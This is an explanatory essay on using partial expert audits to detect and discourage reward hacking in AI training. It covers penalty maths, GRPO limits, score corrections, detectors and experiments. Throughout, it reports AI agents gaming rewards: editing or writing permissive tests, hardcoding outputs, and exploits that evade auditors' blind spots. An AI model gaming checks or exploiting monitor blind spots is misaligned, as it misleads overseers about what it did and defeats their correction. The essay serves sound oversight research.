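A developer who can't afford an hour of expert review for every run could still pay for it on some. Every run would get a cheap score from a quick human rating or an automatic check. Experts would then audit a small random sample in depth, rerunning the code and reading every change. Auditing 2% of 100,000 training runs would take 2,000 expert hours, or about $40,000 in wages at $20 an hour.

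Cheap ratings need an outside check, such as occasional deep audits. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) considers a model trained with an automatic checker that accepts some wrong answers. It proves that the training record is the same whether every accepted answer is right or some are gamed, so no monitor that uses only that record can tell the two cases apart, however long training runs.

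A developer can use the audits to penalise gaming, to correct the cheap ratings, or to train a detector to check every run. Randomly auditing 2% of runs is weak for all three purposes, but it is good for measuring how much gaming remains.

### The penalty that makes gaming unprofitable

Suppose gaming raises a run's reward by g. The developer audits a share p of runs, and the auditors recognise a share a of the exploits they examine. A caught run loses its gain and also pays a penalty L. On average, gaming doesn't pay if

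$$p\,a\,L > (1 - p\,a)\,g$$

With p = 0.02 and a = 0.8, the chance of catching a gamed run is 0.016, so L must exceed 0.984/0.016, or about 61.5 times g. Perfect auditors would lower that threshold only to 49 times g. Doubling the number of audits would instead roughly halve it.

Economists have long studied similar trade-offs in tax auditing, and game theorists study them as inspection games, in which one player decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to check. According to *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025), the inspector in equilibrium checks at a rate equal to the offender's gain divided by the penalty, while the rate of offending depends only on the inspector's own costs and rewards. A harsher penalty therefore leads to fewer inspections and just as many offences. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026)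 finds this "paradox of penalties" in a game between a model that solves problems and a model that audits it, but also cites laboratory experiments in which people responded to penalties more than the theory predicts.

A developer can avoid the paradox by fixing the audit rate in advance. In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), people know the audit rate before they act, so they treat it as an expected cost. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives efficient audit policies but leaves imperfect audits, which are harder to analyse, as an open problem.

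### Why the penalty rarely reaches a learning agent

A taxpayer who knows the audit rate can decide not to cheat, but training changes an agent through the rewards it actually receives. If 10 of 1,000 runs are gamed and each has a 1.6% chance of being caught, auditors will catch 0.16 of them on average, and there is an 85% chance that they catch none. In that case, training reinforces all ten. The agent would have to game 43 runs before the chance of at least one penalty reached 50%.

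Repeated audits work much better when each one covers more. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an auditor checks eight of a company's 20 controls each year and recognises 80% of the faults in those eight. The chance of catching a particular fault is 32% in one year and 69% over three years.

When gaming is rare, false alarms would also cause many penalties to fall on sound runs. If 1% of 2,000 audited runs are gamed and auditors wrongly flag 2% of the sound ones, they penalise about 40 sound runs and 16 of the 20 gamed ones.

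Some training methods shrink large penalties. A common one, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has a model attempt each task several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. Many versions divide each score by the spread of scores in the group. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) proves that this division limits how strongly training can push against a single attempt, however large the penalty. In a group of 16, the limit is −3.75.

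Suppose one attempt games the task and the other 15 fail with the same low reward. If nobody catches the gamed attempt, training gives it a weight of +3.75. If an auditor catches it, the weight can go no lower than −3.75. Auditors would therefore have to catch more than half of these attempts to discourage them, and no penalty, however large, can make up for a 1.6% chance of being caught.

### Correcting the cheap score

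Audits can also correct scores that are too high or too low. Write c for a run's cheap score and d for the score an audit would give it. Unaudited runs keep c, while an audited run gets

$$\hat{s} = c + \frac{d - c}{p}$$

Suppose the date parser with the edited test gets a cheap rating of 1 because its 40 tests pass, but an auditor would give it 0. If auditors check 2% of trajectories, its score stays at 1 in 98% of cases and becomes 1 − 1/0.02 = −49 in the other 2%, so its average score is 0. The honest partial repair might get a cheap rating of 0 because two tests fail, and 0.7 from an auditor. If it is audited, its score is 0.7/0.02 = 35. A scheme that only applied penalties would never give it that credit.

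The corrected score is unbiased only in the sense that it matches, on average, the score auditors would give. If auditors miss one in five test edits, scoring those 1 and the rest 0, test edits get an average score of 0.2.

The correction also adds a lot of noise. Its added variance is

$$\frac{1-p}{p}\,\overline{(d-c)^2}$$

where the bar means an average over runs. At p = 0.02, the added variance is 49 times the mean squared disagreement between the two scores. For the test edit, this means a standard deviation of 7 on a score that should lie between 0 and 1.

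Collecting more cheap labels can't remove this noise. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, study training that mixes a few human labels with many from a language model. They show that the unbiased methods in use have a variance of at least S/n, where n is the number of human labels and S is the variation in the human training signal that the model's labels can't predict. Their own method accepts some bias in exchange for less noise. With very many model labels, the best weight for the human signal is

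$$w = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

where B is the bias in the model's labels. With S = 1 and 200 human labels, a bias of 0.05 gives a weight of 0.33, and a bias of 0.5 gives 0.98. Frankel and colleagues report better results than earlier mixing methods on language models of up to 3 billion parameters. They didn't test the method against gaming, where the bias would grow as the agent learned what the cheap labels miss.

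A developer could instead use audits to estimate how often a cheap judge is wrong, then adjust all its scores. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) does this with a model that judges from screenshots whether an agent has finished its task. If the judge accepts 20% of failures and rejects 10% of successes, the standard adjustment gives an accepted run (1 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2 − 0.1), or about 1.14, and a rejected run about −0.29. These scores add far less noise than a score of −49. But the adjustment assumes the judge's errors are random, so an exploit that the judge always accepts would score 1.14 every time.

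### Measuring how much gaming remains

Noise matters much less when the developer wants a single average over many runs. Prediction-powered inference estimates that average by taking the average cheap score over all runs and adding the average difference found in the audits (audit score minus cheap score). *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that this estimate is unbiased even if the cheap score is biased.

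Suppose 95% of 10,000 runs pass the cheap check, and auditors find that 24 of 200 randomly chosen runs passed it but should have failed. The estimated true pass rate is 95% − 12% = 83%, with a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. The 200 audits alone would give a standard error of about 2.7 points. Adding the cheap scores therefore improves precision about as much as 67 extra audits would. The gain is modest because the scores don't match the audits closely enough.

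Sometimes auditors find no gaming at all. After m clean audits of randomly chosen runs, the developer can be 95% confident that the gaming rate is below about

$$\frac{3}{m\,a}$$

With 300 clean audits, this bound is 1% if auditors are perfect and 1.25% if they recognise 80% of exploits. Lowering it to 0.1% would take 3,000 clean audits with perfect auditors, or 3,750 with 80% detection. A model that cheats can still pass 300 audits. If it cheated at a rate of 0.8%, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in Gray Swan's tests, auditors with 80% detection would find nothing in about 15% of such samples.

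The simplest way to measure the auditors' detection rate is to slip runs with known exploits into their work. If they catch 24 of 30, the estimate is 80%, but the true rate could be as low as 61%, and using that figure raises the bound to about 1.6%. The bound would be higher still if the agent's own exploits were harder to recognise than the planted ones. Each bound applies only to the version of the agent that produced the runs, so a developer would need a new sample as training changes the agent.

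### Choosing which runs to audit

Random audits mostly examine sound runs, so it would be better to audit suspicious runs. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) describes a method that first estimates which cheap labels are unreliable, then requests true labels where a correction would change training most.

To see the risk, suppose 100 of 10,000 runs are gamed. Software flags 500 runs as suspicious, including 60 of the gamed ones, and the other 40 look ordinary. With 200 audits and 80% detection, auditors would catch these numbers on average:

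| How the developer spends 200 audits | Suspicious exploits caught | Ordinary-looking exploits caught |
|---|---|---|
| All at random | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| All on flagged runs | 19.2 | 0 |
| 150 on flagged runs, 50 on the rest | 14.4 | 0.17 |

Auditing only flagged runs catches 12 times as many exploits in total, but it never catches exploits that look ordinary. Training would then shift the agent towards those exploits, just as it shifts the agent towards subtle exploits when raters catch only crude ones.

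Auditing some runs at random keeps the estimate unbiased, as long as the developer weights each result by the inverse of its selection probability. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) gives each item its own selection probability within a fixed budget, then draws at random. In the mixed design above, each unflagged run has about a 0.5% chance of an audit, so a single exploit found in one would count 190 times. The estimate would be right on average but would jump whenever auditors found such an exploit.

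Another complication is that a developer may want to choose new audits based on the results of earlier ones. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most prediction-powered methods for evaluating AI assume a sampling plan that ignores earlier results, though newer methods allow the plan to use them.

### Using audits to train a detector

A detector trained on auditors' findings from a few runs could check every run. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a small network on trajectories of agents working in a terminal. At a false alarm rate of 5%, it caught 83% of the gamed runs on test tasks that were not in its training data. Belenky et al. estimate that the network costs about a ten-thousandth as much per run as a large language model used as a judge.

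These figures probably overstate the detector's accuracy. The agents had been told to cheat, and a language model then rewrote the gamed runs to remove references to those instructions. The sound runs were apparently not rewritten, so the detector may have partly learned to recognise the rewriter's style. Without the agent's explanations, the detector caught only 9% of gamed runs. A second detector, trained only on the instructions, commands and outputs, caught 23%. The exploits it missed consisted mostly of listing, opening and searching files, which honest agents also do.

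Random audits would also supply few gamed runs for training. Belenky and colleagues' dataset contained 2,386 gamed runs, about four fifths of which would have gone into training. If 1% of runs were gamed, 2,000 random audits would find about 20, and the same split would leave about 16 for training. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) avoids the shortage by training one model to find exploits in a reward model and another to detect them, but the detector can learn only from exploits that the first model finds.

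For some faults, an audit can produce a test instead of a label. *TestJack* (2026) describes a system in which an AI auditor examines a randomly chosen attempt at a task, and software runs any new test the auditor writes on every other attempt. If many attempts share a fault, the number of deep audits approaches the number of distinct faults. For the date parser, such a test could be a new date with a time-zone offset. This test would be useless for a different task, whereas a detector might still work.

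### A critic trained on code that survived

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, trained a critic, a detector of general quality, on about 150,000 pieces of work from real coding sessions. Only 4% had an outcome label, the share of the agent's code that survived into the final merged change. A language model labelled every piece for 24 features, such as insufficient testing or a frustrated user. The critic learned to predict both the features and the outcome, so it could also learn from the 96% without outcome labels.

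On new sessions, the critic ranked a successful piece of work above an unsuccessful one 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A critic trained only on benchmark tasks scored 45%. The researchers also had the critic pick the best of eight attempts at each of 148 benchmark problems that agents sometimes solved. It picked a correct one 73.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for random choice and 63.6% for a critic trained without the 24 features.

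Using the critic to choose training examples helped much less. An agent trained on the critic's choices solved 239 of 500 problems, up from 233 before training, while one trained on work whose code had actually survived solved 252.

This is good evidence that a few outcome labels and many that are easier to get can produce a useful critic, but it doesn't show that such a critic detects gaming. Code survival, like Cursor's measure of success, gives credit for test edits that nobody notices, and none of the 24 features specifically covers test edits or hardcoded outputs. The labelled 4% was also not a random sample, because the researchers could label only work they could trace to a particular code change.

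### Repairing a faulty reward

A developer who already has a cheap reward could learn only where it is wrong. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* adds a learned correction to a hand-written reward:

$$r_{\text{repaired}} = r_{\text{original}} + h$$

The method alternates between training an agent on the repaired reward and collecting preferences between that agent's runs and those of a reference agent. A neural network learns the correction h from these preferences. When the original reward ranks a pair correctly, the method keeps h close to zero. When it ranks the pair wrongly, the method favors lowering the worse run's score over raising the better run's. This suits gaming, in which a bad run usually scores too high.

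Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill tested the method on four simulated problems with known exploits. In one, an agent has to water tomatoes but can instead visit a sprinkler that makes them all look watered. In another, self-driving cars raise the average speed on a motorway by blocking the entrance ramp. After two repairs, the method clearly outperformed all the alternatives in three problems and matched the best of them in the traffic problem. It also did at least as well as the alternatives when the reference agent behaved at random.

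The preferences came from a program with access to the true reward, so every exploit counted against the agent. A human rater who thought the tomatoes were watered would have trained the correction to reward the sprinkler exploit. Even with the program's labels, results in an insulin-dosing problem eventually got worse when the researchers trained an agent on the corrected reward for longer.

### Training with partial audits

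Li and colleagues tested a design much closer to cheap scores with rare audits. They trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on programming problems. If the model supplied its own test function, the grader ran it, so the model could pass by writing a test that accepted anything. The problems' real tests served as the audit.

Training continued for 40 steps from a point where about a quarter of the answers were gamed. The researchers audited about a third of the answers that passed the cheap check, and gave every gamed answer they caught a reward well below that of an ordinary failure. Only the choice of answers to audit varied:

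| Answers audited | Gamed answers in the last ten steps |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Single answers, at random | 46–56% |
| All passing answers to random problems | 36–52% |
| All passing answers to the problems with the fewest passes | Close to 0% |

Random audits barely helped, even at more than 16 times the 2% rate. Targeted audits worked because GRPO reinforces an answer most when few others in its group pass. In a group of 16, a single passing answer gets an advantage of 3.75, but if 12 answers pass, each gets only 0.56.

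Targeted audits of 20% of passing answers almost eliminated gaming, but auditing only 10% left it at 40% to 45%. At the 10% rate, a much harsher penalty worked for about 15 steps before gaming returned. Scoring caught answers as ordinary failures wasn't enough either. If every passing answer in a group is gamed, scoring them as failures makes all the rewards equal, so training doesn't push the model away from gaming.

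Li and colleagues also tried unbiased corrections, on arithmetic puzzles with a different model. Auditing about 28% of passing answers reduced gaming to around 2% or less, but the models ended up 6 to 12 percentage points less accurate on new problems than models trained with targeted audits. A model trained with every passing answer audited lost almost none of this accuracy, so the loss came from the correction's noise. The variance multiplier is about 2.6 at a 28% audit rate and would be 49 at 2%.

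Moya and colleagues had more success with random audits, on a simpler task. Their small model had to replace a string of digits according to rules, but the checker tested only the last two digits. Without audits, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing a random quarter of accepted answers raised correctness to 95.2%. Their method pushes the model away from the errors that auditors find without changing the course of the overall acceptance rate. It works only if that push outweighs the reward for gaming. When Li and colleagues tried the original version on a larger model, the model collapsed within one step.

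*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a larger project, with regular audits of agents' trajectories throughout the training of two models. The audits revealed weaknesses in the training tasks, which the developers then fixed. A separate AI grader set the reward for confirmed gaming to zero, and confirmed cases stayed below 2% of trajectories. This figure excludes any gaming the grader missed, and there was no comparison run without audits.

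No published experiment on language-model agents appears to have tested the full design of quick human ratings for every long run and expert audits of a random few. Li and colleagues' audits were test suites that they treated as reliable, and they warn that an audit with blind spots would push a model towards those blind spots. This danger is greater with human auditors than the 80% detection rate suggests, because if auditors miss the same kind of exploit every time, neither a larger penalty nor more audits will discourage it.
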